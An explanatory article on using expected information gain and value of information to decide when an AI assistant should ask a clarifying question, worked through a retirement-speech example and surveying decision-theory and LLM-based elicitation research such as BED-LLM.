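# Estimating the Value of Questions When a User's Preferences Cannot Be Listed

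## What do expected information gain and value of information measure?

A person who asks an AI assistant to write, design or research something usually leaves part of what they want unsaid. The assistant can guess, which risks a result the user dislikes, or ask a clarifying question first, which takes the user's time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has two standard ways to score a question before the user answers it. Expected information gain (EIG) is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, while value of information (VoI) is how much it is expected to improve the finished result.

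Both measures are decades older than AI assistants, and people usually calculate them by summing over a list of the things the user might want. For most creative and analytical work, nobody can write that list, so recent methods use a language model to sample a few possibilities and sum over those instead. The calculation is easiest to follow in a case small enough to list every possibility.

### A retirement speech

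Suppose a user asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement party and gives no other details. This task is open-ended, meaning it has no fixed list of possible outputs and no single correct one. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only unknowns are whether the user wants the speech to be comic or solemn and whether they want it to end with a quotation. That leaves four possible descriptions of what the user wants, each called a preference hypothesis and written θ.

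The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the preference hypotheses. Suppose it assigns 0.8 to comic and 0.2 to solemn, is split 50/50 on the quotation, and treats the two as independent. Utility measures how well an output satisfies a given preference hypothesis. In this example, the right tone adds 1, the wrong tone adds 0, and getting the quotation right adds only 0.02.

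The last component is the answer model, which gives the probability of each answer to a question if a given preference hypothesis is true. The model is trivial for "Comic or solemn?" if users know what they want and say so. Answers to other questions give only indirect evidence of the tone a user wants. Suppose the assistant asks whether the managing director will be at the party, and the answer is yes for a quarter of the users who want a comic speech and half of those who want a solemn one.

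*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way for assistants built on language models. The user has a hidden intent. The assistant has a belief about that intent and a model of how the user replies, and at each turn it chooses whether to ask or act.

### Expected information gain

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a belief is. Its formula is H(θ) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), where b(θ) is the probability of θ. A certainty has 0 bits of entropy, and a 50/50 matter has 1 bit. The tone of the speech, at 80/20, has 0.72 bits. The entropies of independent matters add, so the assistant starts with 1.72 bits of uncertainty about θ.

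If q is a question and y its answer, then

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ|y)]

where E is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how probable the assistant thinks each one is. In words, EIG is the uncertainty now minus the uncertainty that the assistant expects to have left after the answer. Asking about tone leaves only the quotation open, which is 1 bit, so the question gains 0.72 bits. Asking about the quotation leaves the 0.72 bits of tone and gains 1 bit.

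The same quantity has a second form:

EIG(q) = H(y) − E[H(y|θ)]

Here the uncertainty is about the answer. H(y) is how hard the answer is to predict, and the second term is the noise that would still make it hard to predict for someone who already knew the user's preferences. The two forms agree because each equals H(θ) + H(y) − H(θ, y). This quantity, called mutual information, is the overlap between the uncertainty about the preferences and the uncertainty about the answer. The second form is often easier to use because the assistant doesn't have to work out a new belief for every possible answer.

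The question about the managing director shows what the subtraction does. The assistant expects a yes with probability 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Someone who already knew the tone would still have 0.85 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average. Asking the question therefore provides 0.03 bits of information about the tone, although its answer is harder to predict than the answer to the question about tone.

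A single answer can leave the assistant less certain. If it learns that the director is coming, the probability of a comic tone falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the entropy of the tone rises from 0.72 to 0.92 bits. Information gain is guaranteed not to be negative only when averaged over the possible answers, as van Rooy points out in *Utility, informativity and protocols* when discussing how to measure the usefulness of questions in ordinary language.

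The measure goes back to Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which derived it from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to the design of experiments. Lindley was concerned with experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An assistant writing a speech does have to reach a decision, but neither form of EIG includes utility.

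### Value of information

VoI brings utility in. With a for a possible output and U(a, θ) for its utility,

VoI(q) = E[max over a of E[U(a, θ)|y]] − max over a of E[U(a, θ)]

The first term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the answers it might get. The second is the best result it can expect if it writes the speech now.

If the assistant asks nothing, it should write a comic speech and toss a coin to decide about the quotation, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.81. Learning the tone first raises the expected utility to 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so the tone question is worth 0.2. Learning about the quotation first raises it to only 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so the quotation question is worth 0.01. The quotation question has the larger information gain but is worth a twentieth as much as the tone question.

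The 0.2 comes from the one case in five where the user doesn't say "comic" and the answer turns a failed speech into a good one. In the other four, the assistant writes the speech it would have written anyway, so the answer adds nothing to VoI. Van Rooy notes that a question is worth exactly 0 when none of its answers would change what the agent does. Asking whether the managing director is coming is worth 0 for this reason. The assistant learns something from the answer, because the probability of comic becomes 0.67 if the director is coming and 0.86 if not, but it writes a comic speech either way.

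Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, gave the quantity its standard treatment under the name "expected value of sample information". Their analysis begins by listing the acts under consideration, the possible states of the world, the possible experiments and the possible outcomes. They acknowledged that the first step, picking the acts worth considering, is pure intuition. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues credit the idea to them and to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

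*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains that Howard measured the value of information as the most a decision maker should pay for it, while Raiffa and Schlaifer used the increase in expected utility. The two measures can rank sources of information differently when the decision maker is averse to risk. For the speech, costs and benefits are on one linear scale, so both measures give 0.2 as the value of settling the tone.

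### When to ask

A question is therefore worth asking only if its VoI exceeds the utility lost by asking it. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the difference the expected net gain of sampling, and showed that maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing overall expected utility. Suppose each question reduces the user's utility by 0.05 because it takes time and patience.

| Question | EIG (bits) | VoI | VoI minus cost |
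|---|---|---|---|
| Comic or solemn? | 0.72 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Close with a quotation? | 1.00 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Will the managing director be there? | 0.03 | 0 | −0.05 |

Only the tone question is worth asking. An assistant that could ask one question and chose it by EIG would ask about the quotation and end with 0.82 − 0.05 = 0.77, worse than the 0.81 it gets by asking nothing. Asking until no uncertainty remained would give 1.02 − 0.10 = 0.92, while asking about tone alone gives 0.96. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object to EIG on these grounds, since a question can score highly without bearing on the task, and common practice is to keep asking until a budget runs out or the assistant's confidence passes a threshold.

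The subtraction makes sense only if the burden of a question and the quality of a speech are measured on the same scale. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought this requirement less restrictive than it looks, because the scale need not be money. In one of their examples, the director of a clinic uses the number of patients cured to measure both the value of a new drug and the burden of further trials. In another, a scientist decides how many extra observations a given reduction in error is worth. Similarly, the figure of 0.05 means that this user would accept a question if it brought more than a twentieth of the benefit of getting the tone right. It is less clear whether real users have stable trade-offs of this kind.

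Their framework also provides a quick check, because no set of questions can be worth more than learning θ outright. For the speech, that limit is 1.02 − 0.81 = 0.21. If asking each question subtracts 0.05, asking five subtracts 0.25, so it cannot be worthwhile however good the questions are.

The VoI formula gives a one-step estimate, meaning that it assumes the assistant will act right after the next answer. It also treats the first speech as final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues drop that second assumption and let the user correct a draft, so acting also brings in information. Suppose a user who wanted a solemn speech can send back a comic one, at a loss of 0.1 in value. One user in five will do this, which makes the average loss from writing first 0.02, compared with 0.05 for asking. Both routes end with the right tone, so the assistant should no longer ask even about tone.

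(Their terms differ slightly from the usual ones. They use "value of information" for the whole expected utility after the answer, 1.01 for the tone question, and then compare it, less costs, with the value of acting now. When the first speech is final, the decision comes out the same.)

### When the two measures agree

EIG is the VoI for a forecaster whose only output is a set of probabilities for θ, and whose utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the true value of θ. The forecaster does best by reporting their honest belief, which has an expected utility of −H(θ). After an answer, the expected utility is −E[H(θ|y)], so the expected improvement is H(θ) − E[H(θ|y)], which is EIG. José Bernardo published this result in 1979, and Van Rooy explains it using the example of a weather forecaster. Bernardo also showed that, apart from constants, the logarithm is the only utility that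 makes honest reporting optimal while depending solely on the probability given to the true value.

Choosing questions by EIG amounts to assuming that what the user wants is an accurate description of their own preferences. That may be reasonable when the assistant does not yet know what it will have to produce, or when nobody can supply a believable utility function. It is a poor assumption when the assistant has one speech to write and some of the preferences hardly affect it.

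We can rank some pairs of questions without knowing the utility function. The answer about the managing director is in effect a noisy version of the answer about tone, because anyone who knew the tone could simulate it by tossing a suitably weighted coin. A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s implies that the tone question is worth at least as much as the managing director question for every utility function. Neither the tone answer nor the quotation answer is a noisy version of the other, so which question is worth more depends on the utilities.

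A question with an EIG of 0 also has a VoI of 0, because its answer doesn't change the belief. But a question can have a VoI of 0 and a positive EIG, as in the managing director example.

### Why a free answer cannot hurt, and what that assumes

VoI, like EIG, is never negative. If a question takes no time or effort, an assistant with a correct model of the user cannot expect to do worse by asking it.

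The reason is geometric. If we ignore the quotation and let p be the probability that the user wants a comic speech, a comic speech has expected utility p and a solemn one has 1 − p. Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and the highest expected utility the assistant can achieve at each p is given by the higher line. Together, the higher parts of the two lines form a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. The maximum of any set of linear functions is convex, which means that a straight line drawn between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

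The possible beliefs after a question, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to the current belief. For the question about the managing director, 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.8. The expected utility after the answer therefore lies on a straight line between points on the V, while the current expected utility lies on the V itself, which is on or below that line. The tone question moves p to 0 or 1, where the V has height 1, so expected utility rises from 0.8 to 1, a gain of 0.2. The question about the managing director moves p to 0.67 or 0.86, which are both on the same arm of the V, so the line runs along that arm and the gain is zero.

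Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* summarizes the proof as the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to tax policy. A government that picks the best tax regime for each state does at least as well in total as one that imposes a single regime on the whole country.

Philosophers call the result Good's theorem, after a note that I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a closely related argument by Hosiasson in 1931, and an independent proof by Leonard Savage in 1954.

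The theorem applies only when the information is free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities, and when asking for it leaves the outputs as good as they were. Schwarz gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out who the villain is. Finding out is free but ruins the novel. Similarly, an assistant could spoil a speech by checking an anecdote with the retiring colleague.

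The agent must then use the answer to update its belief according to the rules of probability, and choose the best output under the new belief. The theorem does not apply to an assistant that asks about tone and then ignores the reply.

Another requirement is that the possible answers must not overlap, so that the agent can always tell which one it has received. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance can locate the hand only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at an odd number, a glance leaves one odd and two even possibilities, so the evidence favours even. If it is at an even number, the evidence favours odd. Someone who looks, and can then pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins, will therefore buy the losing bet every time and know in advance that this will happen. Whether perception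 works like this is disputed. An assistant reading a typed reply can at least identify the words it received, so the problem seems less serious there than for eyesight.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has definite probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that without them, the value of information can be negative, depending on the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

For an assistant, the most doubtful assumption is probably that its model is right. Every average in the VoI formula uses the assistant's own belief and answer model. Suppose that many users who want a comic speech reply "keep it dignified", meaning only that the jokes should be clean, but the assistant's answer model treats those words as proof that the user wants a solemn speech. The assistant will then discard comic speeches that these users would have liked, even though it calculates a gain from asking.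 An assistant that works from a few sampled hypotheses can also go wrong if none of them resembles what the user wants.

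## What changes when a user's preferences cannot be listed?

Some real tasks are nearly as well defined as the four-hypothesis speech, and the calculation does well on them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models compute VoI in four such settings. In two guessing games, the assistant asked yes/no questions to identify an animal from a list of 100 or a patient's illness from a list of 15. A correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10. In a flight-booking task, the assistant saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict the user's choice among three new ones, which differed on eight features. In a shopping task, the researchers removed details such as colour and size from the user's request, then scored the assistant's purchase by how well it matched the product described in the full request.

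At each turn, the language model gives every candidate a probability, proposes a few questions, and predicts how the user would reply if each candidate were the true one. It then re-estimates the candidates' probabilities given each possible reply. The system uses these numbers to calculate each question's VoI, then subtracts a fixed penalty. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

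Dong and colleagues compared VoI with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tried several settings of the fixed number and the threshold, and kept the best for each task and per-question penalty. VoI needed no such tuning, and it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on the two guessing games combined, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative.

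It lost at the two highest costs in that comparison. At 0.10 per question it scored 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. An appendix reports a narrower loss, 14.14 to 14.40, against a fixed budget of 20 questions with an OpenAI model. The negative score is odd because an assistant that asks only when the gain exceeds the cost should not expect to do worse than by asking nothing. Most likely, some of its probabilities were wrong. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. So even with complete lists, the estimates can be poor enough that the assistant asks questions when it would do better not to.

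The researchers restricted the assistant to closed questions and a fixed set of actions, and they leave fully open-ended dialogue to later work.

### The four lists

The animal game needs lists of the possible animals, guesses and answers, and a table of utilities with a 1 wherever the guess matches the animal and a 0 everywhere else. Neither the lists nor the table are available for a real retirement speech.

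With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of 500 words. Nearly all are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to compare, so the assistant can consider only a few drafts or types of draft. Its estimate of VoI then depends on which ones it considers, and leaving some out can make a question look either less or more valuable than it is. If tone is the only unknown and the belief is 80/20 in favour of comic, comparing a comic speech with a solemn one makes the tone question worth 0.2, as before. An assistant that considers only comic speeches will value every question at 0, because no answer can change what it writes. If it considers comic and solemn speeches along with a warm one with a few gentle jokes, which would score 0.9 with either kind of user, the tone question is worth only 0.1, because the assistant can score 0.9 without asking.

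The list of answers is the easiest to restore, because the assistant can offer multiple-choice options, as Dong and colleagues did. But a user whose real answer isn't among the options has to pick the nearest one or ignore the question. A user who types freely may reply that the colleague hates fuss but the family would enjoy a laugh. A language model can interpret that reply, but nobody would have listed it beforehand.

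A simple rule fills in the utility table for animals, but for speeches each entry is a judgement about how well one draft would suit one possible user. Ten drafts and 20 preference hypotheses require 200 of these judgements, and another language model usually has to make them.

A list of preference hypotheses can fail because it would be too long, because preferences vary continuously, or because it omits something nobody has thought of. People often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies.

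### Long lists and sliding scales

Twenty yes/no details of a speech give 2²⁰ combinations, or a little over a million preference hypotheses. The difficulty is mostly the amount of computation. If the details are independent and utility is the sum of their contributions, the assistant can deal with each one separately, as it did with tone and quotation in the retirement example. Otherwise, it can draw combinations at random from its belief and average over them. The error depends on the number of draws and how much the results vary, and hardly at all on the total number of combinations. This assumes that the assistant has a sensible belief to draw from.

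Other preferences have no natural list because they come in degrees. A user can care about brevity a little, a lot, or anything in between. Researchers worked on this case well before language models, and it is manageable.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, studied choices about prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how a patient feels about each outcome. More than 70 outcomes remained even after impossible and very unlikely combinations were removed, and few patients would sit through an interview long enough to cover them all. They therefore treated each outcome's utility as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and proposed estimating the starting belief about these utilities from databases of utilities reported by earlier patients.

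Chajewska and colleagues use questions called standard gambles. The patient chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst outcome otherwise. If the patient prefers the certain outcome, its utility is at least s. A question could use any of infinitely many values of s, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that only a finite number need checking when the utilities are independent, because the best s is always a point where two courses of action are equally good.

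The V-shaped graph from the discussion of free answers explains why. Suppose a user's taste for brevity, w, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a short speech has utility w and a long one 1 − w. The two tie at w = 0.5. Without asking, the assistant expects a utility of 0.5 from either speech. If it learns whether w is above 0.5, it can expect 0.75, so the question is worth 0.25. If it learns whether w is above 0.9, it can expect 0.59, so the question is worth 0.09. The first question is worth more because it separates the users who should get a short speech from those who should get a long one, while the second groups users with w between 0.5 and 0.9, who should get a short speech, with those who should get a long one.

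After each answer, Chajewska and colleagues estimate how much the patient would lose, on average, if the questions stopped there. They sample complete sets of utilities from the current belief, compute the loss for each, and stop once the average loss is small enough. Today's methods also work from sampled preferences. Chajewska and colleagues drew their samples from a distribution fitted to real people's answers, but a language model's samples are not guaranteed to reflect such answers.

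The approach also had its own troubles. Patients found standard gambles hard to answer, and a significant share gave inconsistent answers even after training. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allowed for this by giving every answer a chance of being wrong. (A POMDP is a standard model of a series of decisions made without full knowledge of the situation.)

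Boutilier mainly objected to the one-step estimate, which Chajewska and colleagues used because looking further ahead was intractable. If no single answer would change the decision, a one-step method stops before the first question, even when two answers together would change it. Suppose an ordinary speech has utility 0.5 for everyone, and a satirical song has utility 1 for users who like both singing and teasing and 0 for everyone else. If half of users like singing and, independently, half like teasing, a yes to either question alone raises the song's expected utility only to 0.5, which is no better than the speech, so each question by itself is worth 0. Asking both raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 0.625, because a quarter of users turn out to want the song.

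Both papers need a probability distribution over utilities, which is hard to justify when there are no records of similar people. Wang and Boutilier's method in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* doesn't need one. An output's regret is how far it falls short of the best output for a given user, and their rule chooses the output whose worst possible regret is smallest. The comic speech and the solemn speech each have a worst regret of 1, while the warm speech with gentle jokes has a worst regret of 0.1. Wang and Boutilier compare ways of choosing questions that reduce this worst-case regret quickly. The rule ignores how likely each user is, so a very rare taste can determine both the output and the questions.

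Boutilier's model lets both the preferences and the questions vary continuously, since a standard gamble can use any probability. But the possible decisions, outcomes and answers to each question are still finite and known in advance, unlike those for a speech.

### Preferences nobody has thought of

Suppose the user would be happiest with a string of short tributes from colleagues, but the assistant has thought only of speeches by one person. More computing won't help, because the assistant hasn't assigned this preference any probability, not even zero. The probabilities of its hypotheses still add up to 1, so nothing in the VoI calculation looks wrong.

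*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that learns what causes what. The agent uses its current beliefs to estimate the value of exploring, as if one of them had to be true, even when surprises have repeatedly forced it to abandon earlier beliefs. If it knew which possibilities were missing, it could give them some probability.

Economists call the discovery of new possibilities "growing awareness." The best-known rule for updating beliefs after such a discovery, from Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same. If comic was four times as likely as solemn, it stays four times as likely after the assistant thinks of tributes. If tributes get a probability of 0.5, comic falls to 0.4 and solemn to 0.1. The theory doesn't determine the 0.5. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's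 starting beliefs either.

Keeping the old odds seems reasonable unless the new idea is evidence about the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to this person that the dialogue could be easy or difficult to follow. They think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so they expect easy dialogue, which they associate with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than it did before, and this change is not irrational. An assistant that realises the colleague may be retiring because of illness should similarly shift its odds towards a solemn speech.

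Schipper (2025) shows in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that the rule can also appear to fail when someone slightly doubts their starting belief. Suppose a person is 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely, gives 10% to the view that one is twice as likely as the other, and acts on whichever view they find most probable. A new distinction then splits the favoured view into ten versions with 9% each, while the rival view stays whole at 10%. The person switches to the rival, so they now act on odds of two to one instead of even odds. This result depends on the person picking one view rather than averaging over all of them. An assistant does the same when it commits to its single most likely account of the user.

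*The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) defines the value of awareness as the improvement in the expected result when a decision maker takes every possibility into account instead of just one. Suppose half of users want a comic speech and half a solemn one, but the assistant has never considered that anyone might want a solemn one. It writes a comic speech, with an expected utility of 0.5. Once it is aware of both tastes, it can write a warm speech with gentle jokes, which raises expected utility to 0.9. If it also asks which kind the user wants, expected utility rises to 1. Awareness is therefore worth 0.4, and the question adds 0.1.

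If the best compromise scored only 0.5 with each user, awareness alone would be worth nothing and the question would be worth 0.5. The two values add up to 0.5 in both cases. Quiggin proves more generally that their sum depends only on how probable the possibilities are and on the best result achievable for each one, so a higher value of awareness means a lower VoI. Most of the benefit comes from thinking of every kind of user when one output can please several of them, and from asking when their tastes conflict. The assistant can't calculate these values in advance for a preference it hasn't thought of.

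Unawareness also removes the guarantee that free information cannot hurt. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent whose beliefs are correct about everything he is aware of, because he can misread what he learns when his awareness changes.

A partial remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) give this entry a probability and a utility. The utility is high for someone excited by the unknown and low for someone who fears it. The probability can fall when a discovery leaves less to find, or rise when a discovery reveals how much was missing.

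The entry lets an assistant assign a value to open questions, which would otherwise have none. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the user wants something the assistant hasn't thought of, and that such a user would rate the assistant's best current draft 0.2 and a properly informed draft 1. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the question is worth asking, but if the chance were only 0.05, the question would be worth at most 0.04 and wouldn't be. All three inputs are guesses about something the assistant cannot describe, so a figure like this is better used to check whether an open question is plausibly worth asking than to rank it precisely against other questions. No entry on a list, even this one, deals properly with a user who hasn't formed a preference yet.

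### When two words mean one thing

When preference hypotheses are written in ordinary language, their wording can change the calculated entropy. If an assistant lists "funny", "humorous" and "solemn" as equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. But "funny" and "humorous" describe the same preference here. Merging them makes the probabilities two thirds and one third and lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits, because it removes the uncertainty about which of the two words to use.

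EIG is less sensitive than entropy to how preferences are described. Renaming "solemn" as "dignified" changes nothing, because the formula uses only the probabilities. More generally, EIG is a form of mutual information, which doesn't change under any one-to-one relabelling. This matters most for preferences that come in degrees. If the assistant measures the taste for brevity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the usual continuous version of entropy rises by 6.6 bits, although the assistant is no less certain than before. The entropy after the answer rises by the same 6.6 bits, so the difference between the two, which is the question's EIG, stays the same.

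Splitting one preference into two synonyms need not distort EIG, even though it is not a one-to-one relabelling. Consider the question "Funny, humorous or solemn?" If the answer model assumes that every user picks the exact word in their hypothesis, the question appears to gain 1.58 bits. If the model instead assumes that users who want a comic speech choose between the first two words roughly at random, 0.67 bits of noise are subtracted and the gain is 0.92 bits, the same as for "Comic or solemn?" Avoiding the distortion therefore depends on an answer model that treats synonyms as interchangeable.

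Even with a perfect answer model, the weights are still wrong, because comic got a probability of two thirds only by having two words on the list. If users are really split evenly, the tone question has an EIG of 1 bit rather than 0.92, and a VoI of 0.5 rather than 0.33. If the list had nine words for comic and one for solemn, the VoI would fall to 0.1, and an assistant might decide not to ask just because English has many synonyms for "comic".

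Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, found that a language model's own probabilities tend to be heavily overconfident in a few hypotheses. They instead ask the model for a varied batch of hypotheses, remove duplicates, and weight the rest equally. Removing duplicates takes care of "funny" and "humorous", but the right treatment of "dry wit" and "slapstick" is less clear. They count once if the assistant treats them as kinds of comedy and twice if it keeps them apart. A sensible test is whether any draft under consideration would suit a user who wants one better than a user who wants the other. If not, the assistant loses nothing by merging them for this task. Someone still has to decide how much weight the merged hypothesis deserves, since equal weights are only a default.

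### Five ways to write down a preference

The wording problem comes from describing preferences in sentences. Here is how five other kinds of description might represent a user who wants a short, warm speech with jokes, but none about age.

| Representation | The same user |
|---|---|
| Weights on features | Warmth 0.5, brevity 0.3, humour 0.2 |
| A paragraph of text | "Keep it warm and short. He enjoys a joke, but nothing about his age." |
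| A partial list of requirements | Under five minutes; no jokes about age |
| A set of acceptable outputs | Drafts 2, 5 and 9, but not 1 or 4 |
| Predicted answers to future questions | "Should it be longer?" 95% no; "Can I tease him about golf?" 70% yes |

Earlier work on elicitation used weights in one form or another. Weights express trade-offs exactly, such as how much warmth the user would give up for a shorter speech. They are also convenient for VoI, because if utility is a weighted sum, the best output depends only on the average weights. Chajewska and colleagues show that when the utility of an outcome is a sum of simpler parts, 27 numbers are enough to describe a patient, instead of more than 70. But weights can't express anything about a feature that nobody included. The rule about jokes also gets lost in the table, since a single weight on humour applies equally to a joke about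 age and any other joke. Adding a feature for every exception brings back the problem of the long list.

A paragraph describing a user's preferences can easily include exceptions, reasons, conditions and vague wishes. Language models readily write such descriptions, so sampling methods often use them. But two descriptions can't be averaged, and "warm and short" doesn't settle how to choose between a warmer speech and a shorter one. The assistant needs a judge, a model or person that scores a draft against the description, and two judges may read the same description differently.

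A list of requirements is easier to check and can accurately reflect how little the assistant knows, but it cannot rank two drafts that both meet every requirement. Its omissions are also ambiguous. If the list doesn't mention a closing quotation, the user may not care about one, or the assistant may not have asked. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will see no reason to ask.

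Some users can't say what they want but recognise it when they see it. A set of acceptable outputs can capture their preferences without a description. It also removes the synonym problem, since two descriptions that fit exactly the same speeches count as the same preference. The full set is as impossible to write out as the list of all speeches, so in practice the assistant has a few examples and must guess which other speeches belong in the set. A yes or no for each draft also doesn't show how much better one acceptable speech is than another, or why draft 4 failed.

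An assistant that represents preferences as predicted answers doesn't need a hidden description of the user. If it can predict the reply to every question it might ask, and how each reply would change its other predictions, it can calculate how much one answer would reduce its uncertainty about the rest, so this representation is well suited to information gain. It gives no utilities unless some of the questions are about quality, such as how the user would rate a particular draft. People's answers can also differ from what they would like. A user may reliably answer that they want no jokes in a speech and then enjoy a draft that has two, so an assistant that predicted the answer perfectly would still leave out jokes the user would have enjoyed.

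## How is expected information gain estimated from sampled preferences?

BED-LLM estimates EIG from a handful of preference hypotheses that a language model writes. Choudhury and colleagues released it in August 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The name stands for Bayesian experimental design with large language models, and Bayesian experimental design is the field that grew out of Lindley's paper.

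### One round of BED-LLM

Each round begins with a batch of hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues prompt the model for a varied list and suggest features to vary, such as age group or genre. The model writes the whole list in one response, so it can avoid repeats, whereas separate requests tend to return the same few answers. In an example from Rainforth's *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), 93 of 200 separate guesses at a mystery person from the arts were Vincent van Gogh.

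The program then removes hypotheses that contradict what the user has already said. For each hypothesis, the model estimates how likely a user with those preferences would have been to give each earlier answer. If any probability is below a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), the program rejects the hypothesis. For example, if the user has said that the colleague hates being teased, the program should reject a hypothesis that calls for affectionate teasing. The program keeps the hypotheses that pass for the next round, when it needs to check them only against the newest answer. If too few remain, the model writes more. Finally, the program deletes duplicates and gives the remaining hypotheses equal weights.

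This filter is useful even though the model can see the conversation when it writes the list. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in 2024, regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew. They suggest two reasons. Well-chosen questions each cover something different, so the model has to reconcile many unrelated facts. The model also could not have learned a particular user's tastes in training.

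Next, the model proposes several multiple-choice questions, with or without the sampled hypotheses in its prompt. If the hypotheses are included, the prompt also includes an instruction to look for questions that divide them into roughly equal groups. This works well for guessing games. When the hypotheses are long, overlapping descriptions of people, the questions tend to fit the sampled paragraphs too closely, so Choudhury and colleagues give the model only the conversation.

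The program estimates the EIG of each proposed question, asks the user the one with the highest estimate, adds the reply to the conversation, and repeats. BED-LLM doesn't subtract a penalty for asking a question, so it needs a separate stopping rule. In the tests, this was mostly a fixed number of questions.

### The estimator

Let θ₁, …, θ_N be the hypotheses that pass the filter, and let p(y|θₙ) be the probability that a user with preference θₙ gives answer y to question q. Averaging over the hypotheses gives the overall probability of each answer:

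p̄(y) = (1/N) Σₙ p(y|θₙ)

The estimate is then

EIG(q) ≈ −Σ_y p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y) + (1/N) Σₙ Σ_y p(y|θₙ) log₂ p(y|θₙ)

This estimate is H(y) − E[H(y|θ)], computed over the sampled hypotheses instead of all possible ones. The first sum is the entropy of the answer. The second is never positive, so adding it subtracts the noise in the answer.

Suppose the model has written four hypotheses about the retirement speech, and the assistant is considering two questions.

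| Sampled hypothesis | Chance of "comic" to "Comic or solemn?" | Chance of "yes" to "Do you like surprises?" |
|---|---|---|
| Dry wit about office life | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Affectionate teasing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A dignified account of the career | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A sincere thank-you | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Average chance** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Entropy of the answer** | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| **Average noise** | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
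| **EIG** | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The assistant can't predict the answer to either question better than a coin toss. For the tone question, about half of that uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, so the answer helps identify the true one. For the question about surprises, all of the uncertainty is noise, because a user who wants dry wit is as likely to say yes as one who wants a sincere thank-you. Neither answer therefore favours any hypothesis.

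The probabilities come directly from the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or letter before writing one. The program can give the model a hypothesis and a question with options A to E, then read off the probability of each letter. It could instead have the model answer many times and count the replies, but that adds random error. BED-LLM needs multiple-choice questions because typed replies have far too many possibilities to add up, and the model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the wording.

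Using a small sample of hypotheses also introduces error. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of hypotheses, so halving it takes four times as many. Ranking the questions can take fewer hypotheses than estimating each question's EIG accurately. Choudhury and colleagues checked this for five candidate questions on a single turn of a single guessing game. The questions came out in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85, although the EIG estimates took more hypotheses to settle. The same model generated all the hypotheses, so this check would not reveal any that the model habitually leaves out.

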